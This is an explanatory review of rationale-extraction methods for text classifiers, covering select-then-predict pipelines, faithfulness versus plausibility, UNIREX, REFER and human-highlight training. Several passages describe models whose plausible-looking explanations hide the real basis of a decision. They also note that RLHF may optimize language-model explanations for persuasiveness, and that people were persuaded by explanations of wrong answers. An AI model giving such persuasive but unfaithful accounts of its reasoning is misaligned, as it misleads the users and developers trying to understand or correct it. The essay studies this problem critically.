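The practical case for these pipelines is that a doctor can check one familiar-looking sentence much faster than a whole article. The annotation figures give a rough idea of the time saved. Annotators took 2.54 minutes on average to answer a question and mark the evidence. Verifiers, who checked existing answers and passages, took about one minute per question, based on a cost of 27 cents at $16.25 an hour. But this estimate is for passages chosen by doctors, and the selector in *Evidence Inference 2.0* found the right sentence only about two-thirds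 of the time.

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for letting large language models quote evidence for their answers, because a quotation gives the reader a basis for refuting the answer. But those models process the whole document, so their quotations lack the guarantee. This hardly matters for checking whether an answer is correct, because a sentence that reports a significant fall in pain supports "significantly decreased" whether or not the model used it. The guarantee matters when the sentence does not support the answer, because with a pipeline the doctor then knows that the predictor received no better evidence from the article.

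### What the guarantee covers

Two texts that are identical after masking must get the same prediction. If we change "thin" to "dull" in the film review and the selector still picks "acting is superb", the prediction cannot change, because the predictor's input is the same.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. That is true of the predictor but too strong for the model as a whole, because an unselected word can affect the prediction by changing what the selector picks. After the change to "dull", the selector might pick "plot is dull" instead, and the prediction would probably be "negative".

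The guarantee also depends on the predictor encoding the selected words separately from the rest of the review. If it received the vectors the selector's BERT computed from the full review, the vector for "superb" could carry information about "thin". DeYoung and colleagues therefore note that their claim of inherent faithfulness assumes the model's parts are independent.

The guarantee also does not cover input that bypasses the selector. In the clinical-trial pipeline, the predictor receives the full question as well as the selected sentence. *Evidence Inference 2.0* reports an F1 of 0.51 for a classifier given only the question, so for some articles the selected sentence may have contributed little to the answer.

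Even where the guarantee applies in full, it does not show how the predictor used the selected words. Given "acting is superb", the predictor may have used only "superb". Glockner and colleagues make the same point about their own selections, which identify the sentence behind a prediction but not which parts of it mattered. They also give an example in which a different selection would have worked as well, using the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the document says that she married four times, and the next says that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence would support the claim, so selecting one does not show that it was necessary for the prediction.

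The guarantee also does not cover why the selector chose the words it did. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses its input.

### What separate training removes

When the selector and predictor are trained jointly, the selector's choice of tokens can come to signal the label regardless of what the tokens mean. Suppose the selector picks full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of "positive", the task loss falls, and the gradient then pushes the selector to pick more full stops from them. Liu and colleagues show an admittedly cherry-picked beer review in which a jointly trained selector selected only a full stop and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

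A pipeline breaks this loop because the selector is fixed before the predictor starts learning. In FRESH, the predictor can still adapt to patterns in the extractor's output, since it trains on that output. The predictor in *Evidence Inference 2.0* can't do this because it trains on the doctors' passages. In this respect, a pipeline built on human highlights is safer than FRESH without human highlights.

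But the selector can determine the label and pass it to the predictor without any feedback from the predictor. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) prove this in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* with a simple construction. An ordinary classifier is first trained on full texts. The selector then picks the first word of a text if the classifier says "positive" and the first two words if it says "negative". A separate predictor trained on these selections can reproduce the classifier's answer just by counting the words. No gradient runs from the predictor to the selector, and the predictor sees only the selected words, yet the selection reveals nothing about why the text got its label.

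Zheng and colleagues then disguise the trick. The selector picks the three most positive words if the classifier predicts "positive" and the three most negative if it predicts "negative". For our film review, a reader might see "acting", "is" and "superb" and notice nothing wrong. One could also train a single network to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together, which would hide the decision inside a selector that looks ordinary.

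FRESH follows the same order of steps. It trains a full-text classifier (the support model), selects text based on that model's scores, and then trains a separate predictor. FRESH doesn't deliberately encode the support model's answer in the selection, but the scores can still reflect it. For example, a support model that leans towards "positive" may well score "superb" above "thin" because of that leaning.

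Human highlights can also give the selector information about the label, because annotators mark evidence for a label they have already chosen or been given. In e-SNLI, the instructions even made the location of the highlights depend on the label. Annotators could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair, but had to mark words in both sentences of a contradiction. A selector that reproduces these highlights well must first infer much of the label, even if it never receives a gradient from the task loss.

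In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selection could serve as an honest summary for the predictor only if the selector had no access to the task. They knew of no model that met this condition.

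## The view that human-like selections can hide where the decision was made

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the predictor uses only the selected words, but they object that the selector may already have chosen the label. Such a selector, which they call dominant, chooses the label from one part of the text and passes on another part that will lead the predictor to the same label. Their first example is a selector trained on human highlights, because this training rewards it for passing on words that look like good reasons.

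### The "Iran" example

In an invented example, a model classifies a favourable film review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," as negative and displays the selection "disappointed". The selector was reacting to "Iran", which went with negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" did, since people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the prediction to positive. The selector has learned not to pick "Iran" because annotators would not highlight a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. A reader who saw only the selection would wrongly conclude that the model gave too much weight to a mild complaint.

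It may seem odd that "disappointed" can produce a confident prediction if it is weak evidence. Some made-up numbers show how this happens. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain the word:

| Reviews containing "disappointed" | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also mention Iran | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Don't mention Iran | 360 | 440 | 45% |
| All | 540 | 460 | 54% |

Suppose also that annotators highlighted "disappointed" in all 540 negative reviews and in none of the positive ones, and that the selector's only useful clue is whether a review mentions Iran. Its best estimate of the probability that "disappointed" was highlighted is then 0.90 if the review mentions Iran and 0.45 if it doesn't. With a cut-off of 0.5, the selector picks "disappointed" in the 200 reviews that mention Iran. In the other 800, it selects something else, such as "interesting".

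The predictor never receives "Iran". But 180 of the 200 selections of "disappointed" in its training data come from negative reviews, so it learns to treat the word as strong evidence:

p(negative | the text contains "disappointed") = 0.54

p(negative | the selector picked "disappointed") = 0.90

The second probability is the same as it would be if the predictor could also read "Iran". If we change "Iran" to "Hawaii", the selector's estimate for "disappointed" drops to 0.45, so it passes "interesting" to the predictor instead, which then predicts "positive". Liu and colleagues formalize the general point that a predictor learns the probability of a label given the words and a particular selector. Earlier research treated this as the probability given the words alone.

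This calculation does not require joint training. The selector was trained only on highlights, and it used "Iran" because predicting the label helps it predict what annotators marked. A predictor trained directly on the human highlights would be even more likely to follow the selector, because "disappointed" would appear only in negative reviews in its training data.

An unsupervised selector might well have selected "Iran" as the most useful word. That selection would look absurd, and the reader would discover the bias. In this example, training on highlights removes evidence of the bias from the explanation but leaves the bias in the model.

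### What readers take a selection to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research into how people explain behaviour to say what is wrong with the "disappointed" selection, taking much of it from Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They distinguish two parts of an explanation. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to an action. Social attribution ascribes an intention to whoever acted, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People ascribe intentions even to things that have none. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants described moving shapes as having emotions and aims. Similarly, if a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form, users may say it believes that all doctors are men.

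The causal account of the Iran prediction is correct as far as it goes: the selector removed every word except "disappointed", and the predictor labelled what remained. The trouble comes from the purpose that readers ascribe to the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two likely readings:

- **Summary:** the selector condensed the text without having an answer in mind, and the predictor then judged the text from the summary.
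- **Evidence:** something had already settled the answer, and the selection consists of words that support it.

Because a select-then-predict model selects words before it predicts, the selection looks like a summary of the input. With a dominant selector, the real order is what Jacovi and Goldberg call "predict-select-predict", in which the selector makes a hidden first prediction and chooses words based on it. The selection is therefore not a summary, and it isn't reliable evidence for the answer either, because nobody has checked whether the words would support that answer without the selector's influence.

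Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations to be aligned as well as faithful. They call a faithful explanation aligned if the model behaves in the way that people infer from the explanation. The guarantee of faithfulness in the previous section does not ensure alignment.

A selection that hides where the decision was made can mislead a developer who is trying to fix an error. In the Iran review, the selection suggests that the predictor misread "disappointed", so the developer might add training examples with that word. But the fault is in how the selector responds to "Iran", and the new examples may not fix it.

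Jacovi and Goldberg's second example concerns a customer who wants to dispute a decision. Two fictional models read a long, mixed review of a book holder and both answer "positive". One selects only "nice", while the other selects enough text to serve as a summary. If the customer asks whether the product's sturdiness played any role, the first selection doesn't provide an answer, because the selector's choice of "nice" may already have depended on sturdiness. The second selection is more informative only if its selector actually summarized the review. The architecture cannot ensure this, so the longer selection may just be a longer justification.

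Alignment is harder to measure than faithfulness because it depends on what readers assume. Jacovi and Goldberg reasoned their way to a list of these assumptions without studying readers, and they expect the assumptions to vary with task and use. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) later developed the idea into a framework in which an explanation's success depends partly on what the person understands from it.

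### Why Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility an ethical issue

Jacovi and Goldberg strongly disagree that plausibility would solve the problem. Readers would reject a selection of stray punctuation marks, but the Iran selection misleads them because it is an entirely plausible reason for a negative label.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people explain things for different purposes, such as learning, checking whether someone else has understood, assigning blame or persuading. A person who uses a model's explanation wants to understand the decision. Persuasion is the explainer's goal, so training a model to be persuasive serves a purpose its user never asked for. The conflict is sharpest when the model is wrong, because an explanation designed to convince makes the mistake look reasonable instead of exposing the faulty reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to a lie rather than an honest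 mistake, and conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

The outcome of the arithmetic above misleads the reader, and the designer chose the training target, though "lie" is a strong word when no one intended to deceive. Human explanations are also an uncertain target. Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. Miller notes in a survey that simple explanations may increase trust more than more likely ones do.

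Researchers have raised the same concern about large language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, effectively optimizes its explanations for plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

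The ethical charge doesn't apply to every use of highlights. A developer may train on them to teach the model which evidence to use, without wanting to persuade anyone. If the model then stops relying on "Iran", both the decision and the explanation have improved. The charge applies when training changes the selection but not the basis of the decision, and the selections alone can't show whether that has happened.

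### Selectors that people cannot follow

Zheng and colleagues take a similar view. They construct a disguised selector that picks sentiment words to match a black box's decision. This selector would be hard to tell apart from one trained on highlights, because annotators of film reviews also mark sentiment words that fit the label.

Proponents of this view conclude that a selection explains little unless people understand how the selector chose it. They compare selections to the numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The final layer uses only those numbers, and similar images tend to have similar numbers. Yet researchers rarely treat them as an explanation, because a black box produced them. Selected words are easier to read, but they also come from a black box.

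To see how well people could understand real selectors, Zheng and colleagues trained two small models on SST, using five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. One was the REINFORCE-trained model of 2016. The other gave each word a weight between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted every word with a non-zero weight as selected.

They then made small changes to the test sentences. They hid one noun, verb or adjective, used BERT to generate 30 replacements, and kept only those also listed in a dictionary of synonyms. For example, "piece" became "slice" and "story" became "narrative". Graduate students checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same, and that the original selection was still adequate in all 91. Zheng and colleagues analysed only the changes that left the model's prediction the same, so one would expect the selection to stay the same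 too.

| | Model with weights | REINFORCE model |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (five labels) | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Word changes that altered the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Share of selection changes at the replaced word itself | 29.6% | 78.3% |

The last row is important for interpreting the one above it. If the selector chose "piece" but does not choose its replacement, "slice", it has responded to the new word, which is unsurprising. It is stranger when a replacement causes the selector to add or drop a different word. According to the full figures, this happened roughly 30 times per 100 replacements in the model with weights, but only about 5 times in the REINFORCE model. The higher figure may exaggerate the problem, because a weight that rises from zero to 0.01 counts as a new selection.

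In the user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections before and after a word change. Each question then showed them two versions of such a before-and-after pair, one real and one mismatched, and they tried to pick the real one. They got 45 of 80 right. Guessing would give 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the result is consistent with guessing. The test is also hard, because someone could have a good general idea of what a selector looks for and still fail to predict which borderline word it would drop after a small edit.

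Neither selector was trained on highlights, so we cannot infer from the 33.5% and 22.6% figures how often supervised selectors change their selections. Training on highlights might well make a selector steadier, since people would probably mark the same words whether a review said "piece" or "slice". But a steady selector could still hide where the decision was made. The selector in the Iran example could pick "disappointed" after every harmless edit and still base its decision on "Iran". The construction also applies to supervised selectors, because it requires only that the selector be flexible enough to infer the label and choose suitable words.

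### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to make the order of the steps explicit. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor first labels the full text. The selector then has to find words from which the same predictor gives the same label:

label = predictor(text)

predictor(mask ⊙ text) = label

The first line is the prediction and the second is the check. The selector cannot influence the label, because the predictor has already assigned it. Since the decision uses the full text, accuracy doesn't drop as it did with FRESH on short reviews. The reader can take the selected words as evidence for the decision, and the check confirms that they support it.

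Many selections can pass this check, including trivial ones such as "nice" in the book-holder review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also ask why the predictor chose this label rather than another. They start with words that lead the predictor to the other label and look for the shortest addition that restores the original answer. In one of their examples, a BERT classifier put a news item about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology, although its gold label was business. Given only the body of the article, the classifier answered "business". Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline restored the wrong answer, which gives a developer a useful clue about the source of the error.

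However, the check would not expose the problem in the Iran review. Suppose the predictor receives the whole review and outputs "negative" because of "Iran", while a selector trained on highlights picks "disappointed". With the made-up numbers, the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.54 from "disappointed" alone, so the label stays the same and the selection passes the check. The reader can correctly conclude that "disappointed" supports the label, but would not know that "Iran" decided it.

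Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the selected words need not include all the evidence the predictor used. To find the rest, someone would have to delete "disappointed" and see that the prediction stayed negative, or give the predictor "Iran" by itself. The design makes such experiments easier because the predictor accepts both full and masked texts.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, build something similar into training. Their network labels the full input and gives each word a score. It then makes a second pass in which only the high-scoring words remain. The loss is

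loss = prediction loss + λ · loss on the second pass + ξ · size of the selection

where the second pass should reproduce the label from the first. With BERT on IMDB film reviews, the network selected 29% of the words, and the label stayed the same for 98% of test reviews when placeholders replaced the rest. On pairs of sentences from SNLI, it selected 39% and the label held for 96%. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on both. When random words replaced the rest instead, the selections grew to 50% and 54%, so the words that count as sufficient depend on what fills the gaps.

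These results show that the approach is practical at BERT's size, but they fall a little short of Jacovi and Goldberg's guarantee, which requires every selection to pass. Training the parts together also brings back an old risk, because the network that chooses the words also learns to classify what remains and could learn to recognize its own patterns of selection.

### Objections to predict-select-verify

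Zheng and colleagues think the design puts the steps in the wrong order. In their view, the selector should collect evidence without bias, and the classifier should then weigh it. If the prediction comes first, the selected words played no separate role in producing it. Jacovi and Goldberg would reply that current selectors already decide first, and that it is better to do so openly. The disagreement is partly about what people want from an explanation. Supporting evidence only partly explains what led to a decision, but it may give someone who wants to challenge the decision enough to start with.

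Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) also argue, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, that an explanation is misaligned in Jacovi and Goldberg's own sense if readers expect the words the model relied on but get words chosen after the decision. Predict-select-verify avoids this only if readers know they are looking at supporting evidence. For explanations written by language models, Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend that people treat them as arguments to assess, not as reports of how the model reached its answer. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so presenting it as an argument is not enough.

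Zheng and colleagues also object that the check, like the sufficiency score, relies on the model's response to a text with most of its words missing, and that response may be arbitrary. Hase and colleagues give the simple example of training BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measuring a word's importance by replacing it with BERT's placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in that training, so the model's response to it depends largely on things like the model's starting weights. Any importance score computed from that response partly reflects these arbitrary factors.

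Training the predictor on masked texts as well as full ones partly answers this objection. Jacovi and Goldberg did this with randomly masked texts, and Hase and colleagues later tested the idea on six datasets by adding a masked copy of each training text, with between 5% and 50% of its words left in. The models became much more robust to missing words, and their accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. Hase and colleagues do not claim that this removes every accidental influence, but it can make masked text familiar to the predictor, so the objection is much weaker against a model trained this way.

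### How often selectors decide first

The Iran review and Zheng and colleagues' construction show that a select-then-predict model can select reasonable-looking words that don't reveal how it made its decision. They don't show how often training on highlights produces such a model, because Jacovi and Goldberg invented the review and Zheng and colleagues designed their selector to behave this way. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that the mask alone, or counts of punctuation and capitals in the selected text, predicted labels better than chance, but those selectors had not been trained on highlights either.

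Judging by the made-up numbers, the effect seems to depend heavily on the data. Suppose 60% of the reviews without "Iran" were negative instead of 45%. The selector would then give "disappointed" a probability above 0.5 and pick it whether or not a review mentioned Iran, so changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would no longer affect the prediction. A hidden clue decides the label only if it changes which words the selector passes on, and it probably would not in a review full of clear praise.

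In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) looked for cases where unselected words affect the prediction through the selected ones, which they call a handshake. For example, a selector might respond to "very good" by selecting only "very", and the predictor might learn that "very" means a high rating. They fed each selection back into the whole model as if it were a complete review, and ruled out a handshake if the selector picked all the same words again.

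Camburu and colleagues applied this test to the 2016 model on beer reviews. The selection changed for 15.9% of reviews when the model rated appearance, 39.2% for palate and 72.0% for aroma. They treat these changes only as possible handshakes, because the selector may just have dropped an unimportant "the" the second time. The test can also miss cases where two unselected words push the prediction in opposite directions, since it removes both at once. The rate of changed selections varied by more than a factor of four between models that had the same architecture and settings but predicted different ratings, so assuming a typical rate for supervised selectors would be risky.

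Training on human highlights could raise or lower the rate of hidden decisions. Highlights discourage the selector from displaying a word like "Iran", which makes a hidden decision more likely wherever that word is useful. But they may also teach the selector to use better evidence, which would make "Iran" less useful. To separate the two effects, one could train the same model with and without highlights, swap words that neither version selects, and count how often each version's prediction changes.

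## The view that models should be trained and scored for both

In the Iran review, the selection "disappointed" misleads the reader because a different word determined the label. One response is to keep training the selector to match human highlights, and to train the predictor until it depends on the highlighted words. Researchers who take this approach give plausibility and faithfulness separate terms in the loss and report scores for both. Chan and colleagues developed this approach most fully in UNIREX.

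Unlike a select-then-predict model, UNIREX has a predictor that reads the whole text to assign the label. Its selector marks words for the reader, but the label might not depend on any of them, so the design doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Chan and colleagues accepted this because models that hide most of the text from the predictor usually lose accuracy. They use training penalties to make the predictor depend on the marked words.

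### How UNIREX ties the predictor to the selection

The loss covers the task, faithfulness (in two terms) and plausibility:

loss = task loss + a · comprehensiveness loss + b · sufficiency loss + c · highlight loss

The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. The highlight loss is the usual word-by-word cross-entropy against the human mask. For the other two, let CE(text) be the predictor's cross-entropy on a text, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the gold label. Then

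comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, CE(full text) − CE(text without selection)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, CE(selection alone) − CE(full text)) + m

where m is a margin that can differ between the two losses.

Suppose the selector marks "the acting is superb" in the film review, but the predictor relies on "but". The predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.80 without the marked words. The cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.22, so with a margin of 1 the comprehensiveness loss is about 0.88. Training lowers this loss by reducing the probability of "positive" when the marked words are missing. The loss is 0.06 when that probability is 0.35 and reaches zero at about 0.33. Without the margin, the predictor could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by giving the wrong label a higher and higher probability on texts with the marked words removed.

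Chan and colleagues average both losses over ERASER's five cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of words. They use the gold label because the predicted label keeps changing during training.

The experiments used two main architectures. In the dual version (DLM), the selector and the predictor are separate language models. Gradients cannot pass through the all-or-nothing choice of the top words, so the faithfulness losses update only the predictor, which adapts to the selector's choices. The highlight loss updates only the selector, which learns to copy human highlights. In the shared version (SLM), the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the network that turns words into vectors, and have separate output layers. Every loss updates the encoder, so the selector has more access to what the predictor computes. Both versions use BigBird, a model of about BERT's size that accepts up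 to 4,096 tokens.

### Highlights alone and highlights with faithfulness losses

The most useful comparison is between two dual models, DLM-P and DLM-FP. DLM-P trains its selector on highlights and its predictor on the task alone. DLM-FP adds the faithfulness losses. Each cell in the table gives the result for DLM-P and then for DLM-FP, averaged over three training runs. The last column is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the other datasets.

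| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Token F1 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 94.9 → 93.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.024 → 0.283 | 0.238 → 0.216 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 95.8 → 94.3 |
| CoS-E | 0.180 → 0.293 | 0.390 → 0.321 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 64.1 → 62.5 |
| MultiRC | 0.127 → 0.135 | 0.322 → 0.165 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 69.9 → 67.5 |
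| e-SNLI | 0.311 → 0.335 | 0.371 → 0.346 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 90.8 → 90.5 |

On SST, the faithfulness losses more than doubled comprehensiveness and cut sufficiency by about a third, while accuracy fell by one point. Overlap with the highlights hardly changed, as one would expect when both selectors learn from the same loss, so the changes in the other scores came from the predictor.

The Movie Reviews row shows that selections can be very plausible but score low on faithfulness. DLM-P matched the highlights very closely, yet deleting its selections lowered the predicted probability by only 0.024 on average. Long reviews repeat their verdict, which keeps comprehensiveness down, but repetition can't be the whole explanation. A version of UNIREX that picks words using the predictor's gradients, without highlights, had a token F1 of only 0.36 on the same reviews but reached a comprehensiveness of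 0.505. DLM-FP's average of 0.283 has a standard deviation of 0.217, so its three runs must have differed widely.

The gains were uneven elsewhere. MultiRC improved only on sufficiency, and e-SNLI barely improved. The task score fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points on all five datasets.

This method can work with few highlights. When only 0.5% of the SST training texts (about 35) had highlights, the dual and shared models still reached an AUPRC of around 0.75. Chan and colleagues achieved this by repeating the highlighted texts so that every training batch contained some.

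Chan and colleagues rank methods with a composite score. For each measure, the worst method gets 0, the best gets 1 and the others fall in between. The composite is the average of the faithfulness, plausibility and task performance scores. On Movie Reviews, DLM-P had the lowest faithfulness score of the 16 methods but still came third overall, because its plausibility and task scores were excellent. A reader who cares mainly about faithfulness is better off ignoring the composite, or at least changing its weights, which Chan and colleagues allow.

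### Training the predictor towards arbitrary words

If the losses can make a predictor depend on highlighted words, they might also make it depend on any other words. Chan and colleagues tested this on SST by replacing the selector with fixed masks and training only the predictor. One mask came from the human highlights, one was their inverse, and one was random. The fourth came from integrated gradients, a method that scores words by adding up the predictor's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real text.

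| Words the predictor was trained towards | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| Human highlights | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Everything except the highlights | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |

The predictor's comprehensiveness was about the same for the words people ignored as for the words they highlighted. Sufficiency was much worse for the ignored words, presumably because words like "and" and "the" carry little information about a film, however much the predictor is trained. The inverted mask has no untrained comparison, so we don't know how much of the 0.242 came from training. Still, high comprehensiveness on its own is weak evidence that a predictor uses sensible words.

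It's odd that DLM-FP, whose selector only imitates the highlights, beat the real highlights on both scores. One possible reason is that human masks contain only ones and zeros, so they don't rank the highlighted words, while the scores depend on which words come in the top 1% or 5%.

### Letting the selector adapt as well

In UNIREX's dual version, the faithfulness losses can change only the predictor. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) lets them change the selector too. It adds random noise to the word scores and picks the top words. It then shifts the scores using the gradient of the loss, picks again, and uses the difference between the two masks as the selector's training signal.

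| Dataset | Trained for | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Plausibility | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.79 | 87.8 |
| e-SNLI | Faithfulness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.44 | 90.7 |
| e-SNLI | Both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.81 | 91.1 |
| CoS-E | Plausibility | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.70 | 61.4 |
| CoS-E | Faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.38 | 63.2 |
| CoS-E | Both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.69 | 64.2 |

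Training for both properties lost almost nothing on e-SNLI, but on CoS-E it lost more than half of the comprehensiveness that training for faithfulness alone had achieved. When Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the weights of the two goals on CoS-E, they found a slight inverse relation between plausibility and faithfulness, and concluded that their method couldn't improve the trade-off beyond a certain level. They report a 3% gain over earlier methods on this dataset, but in their full results, REFER's best composite score is 0.808, just below UNIREX's 0.813. I am also wary of the two sufficiency scores of exactly zero, which are surprising if the predictor reads the whole text.

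### Trading accuracy for plausibility

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) trained classifiers without a rationale selector and explained their predictions afterwards with LIME, which deletes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. To make the explanations more plausible, they added a loss that trains the classifier to give the gold label a higher score on the human highlight than on random words from the same text.

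The weight on this loss determines how much accuracy the classifier may lose. Resck and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to find about 30 weightings that trace the Pareto frontier, the set of models where improving on one goal means getting worse on the other. They then picked one model by eye for each of nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

Plausibility rose in all nine cases, though often only slightly. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, AUPRC rose by 1.1 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.8. A much simpler classifier based on word counts gained 7.0 points of AUPRC on the same data but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. For the language models, Resck and colleagues trained only the final layer, which limited how much the classifier's use of the text could change.

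Sufficiency improved by 0.25 for DistilBERT on HateXplain, while comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03. Part of the sufficiency gain comes from training the classifier on isolated highlights, which makes it more confident on isolated words at test time.

### Attention trained on highlights

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 train a model's attention to match human highlights and then score it for both plausibility and faithfulness, mostly still with BERT-sized models. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* adds a penalty for the mismatch between the highlights and one of BERT's attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. Compared with plain BERT on HateXplain, the explanations matched human highlights much more closely, with the IOU-based score rising from 0.130 to 0.539. The evidence on faithfulness was mixed, since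 sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013 but comprehensiveness worsened slightly from 0.447 to 0.417.

The results hardly depended on which head in the upper half of the network received the training. That makes the method robust, but if almost any of BERT's 144 heads can learn to display human-like weights without reducing accuracy, the others may still work much as they did before.

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, varied the highlights themselves, because annotators of hate speech often mark different words. They compared majority masks with "soft" highlights, which give each word a graded weight. They also used two versions of comprehensiveness: the usual one, which deletes words, and a soft one, which perturbs each word in proportion to its attention weight. On Portuguese Instagram comments, the two versions disagreed sharply:

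| Attention trained on | Usual comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority highlights | 0.454 | 0.430 |
| Soft highlights | 0.142 | 0.554 |

Which model looks more faithful therefore depends on the metric. These figures come from a single random seed, but the gap on the usual measure is large.

Other researchers use faithfulness scores to judge the highlights before training on them. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) assumes that experts' highlights in cancer reports are plausible but perhaps not faithful, and tests whether removing those with poor sufficiency gives better training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examines how the sufficiency of human highlights relates to how much a model improves when trained on them. It covers both BERT-type models and autoregressive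 models, which generate text one token at a time.

### When the score is also the training target

The main criticism of this approach is that a score stops being independent evidence once a model has trained on it. In UNIREX's ablations, the scores depended on the training loss. On SST, the shared model scored 0.350 on comprehensiveness when trained with the comprehensiveness loss alone, but only 0.166 with the sufficiency loss alone. Chan and colleagues also chose their loss weights using the composite score, which includes both measures.

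A predictor can get a high score without using the selected words when it reads the complete text. The predictor that relies on "but" in the film review can lower its comprehensiveness loss by learning to rely on "superb" instead. It can also learn to make less confident predictions whenever a text has gaps, and go on using "but" in complete texts. The sufficiency loss makes this second solution harder, because the predictor must then be confident when "the acting is superb" appears alone. However, a predictor that can use "superb" when it has nothing else may still rely on "but" when both are present.

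Supporters can reply that they want to change the predictor, so a larger drop in probability after deleting the selection is what they were aiming for. Resck and colleagues make a related argument against Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection. They say they change how the model decides and let the explanation follow, and never train the explainer to persuade anyone. This defence suits their method better than UNIREX, whose selector learns directly from highlights.

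Chan and colleagues also have evidence that the effect extends beyond the training data. They trained models on SST and tested them, without further training, on other datasets. On Yelp reviews, DLM-FP had a comprehensiveness of 0.265, against 0.138 for DLM-P. On a hate-speech dataset, where both models were almost useless as classifiers, DLM-FP still scored better on comprehensiveness (0.167 against 0.122) and sufficiency (0.115 against 0.246). These results are good evidence against the suspicion that the predictor memorized its training texts, but they don't address the criticism about gaps, because the tests on new datasets delete words in the same way.

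A better check would leave the text complete and change something the predictor ought not to rely on. REFER's results on HANS are close to such a check. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts, such as assuming that "The judges admired the doctors" entails "The doctors admired the judges" because the words are the same. After training on e-SNLI for both properties, REFER's sufficiency on HANS improved from 0.305 to 0.071 and its comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320, but its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%. The faithfulness scores improved with no sign that the model relied less on shortcuts. HANS is a demanding test here, since highlighting words can't teach a model much about word order, but it provides a kind of evidence that the training losses can't provide by themselves.

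### What this view concedes to the other two

Supporters of joint training give up the guarantee that select-then-predict models offer for every text. A reader of a UNIREX selection knows only how faithful the selections are on average over many texts. Even on SST, DLM-FP's probability for its own prediction fell by 0.167 on average when it received only the selection, so the rest of the text often mattered, and a reader can't tell from a selection whether it did in that case.

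They also concede much of Jacovi and Goldberg's diagnosis. The extra losses are needed only if training on highlights isn't enough to make a selection faithful, and DLM-P's comprehensiveness of 0.024 on Movie Reviews suggests that it isn't. UNIREX also labels the full text before it selects words, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

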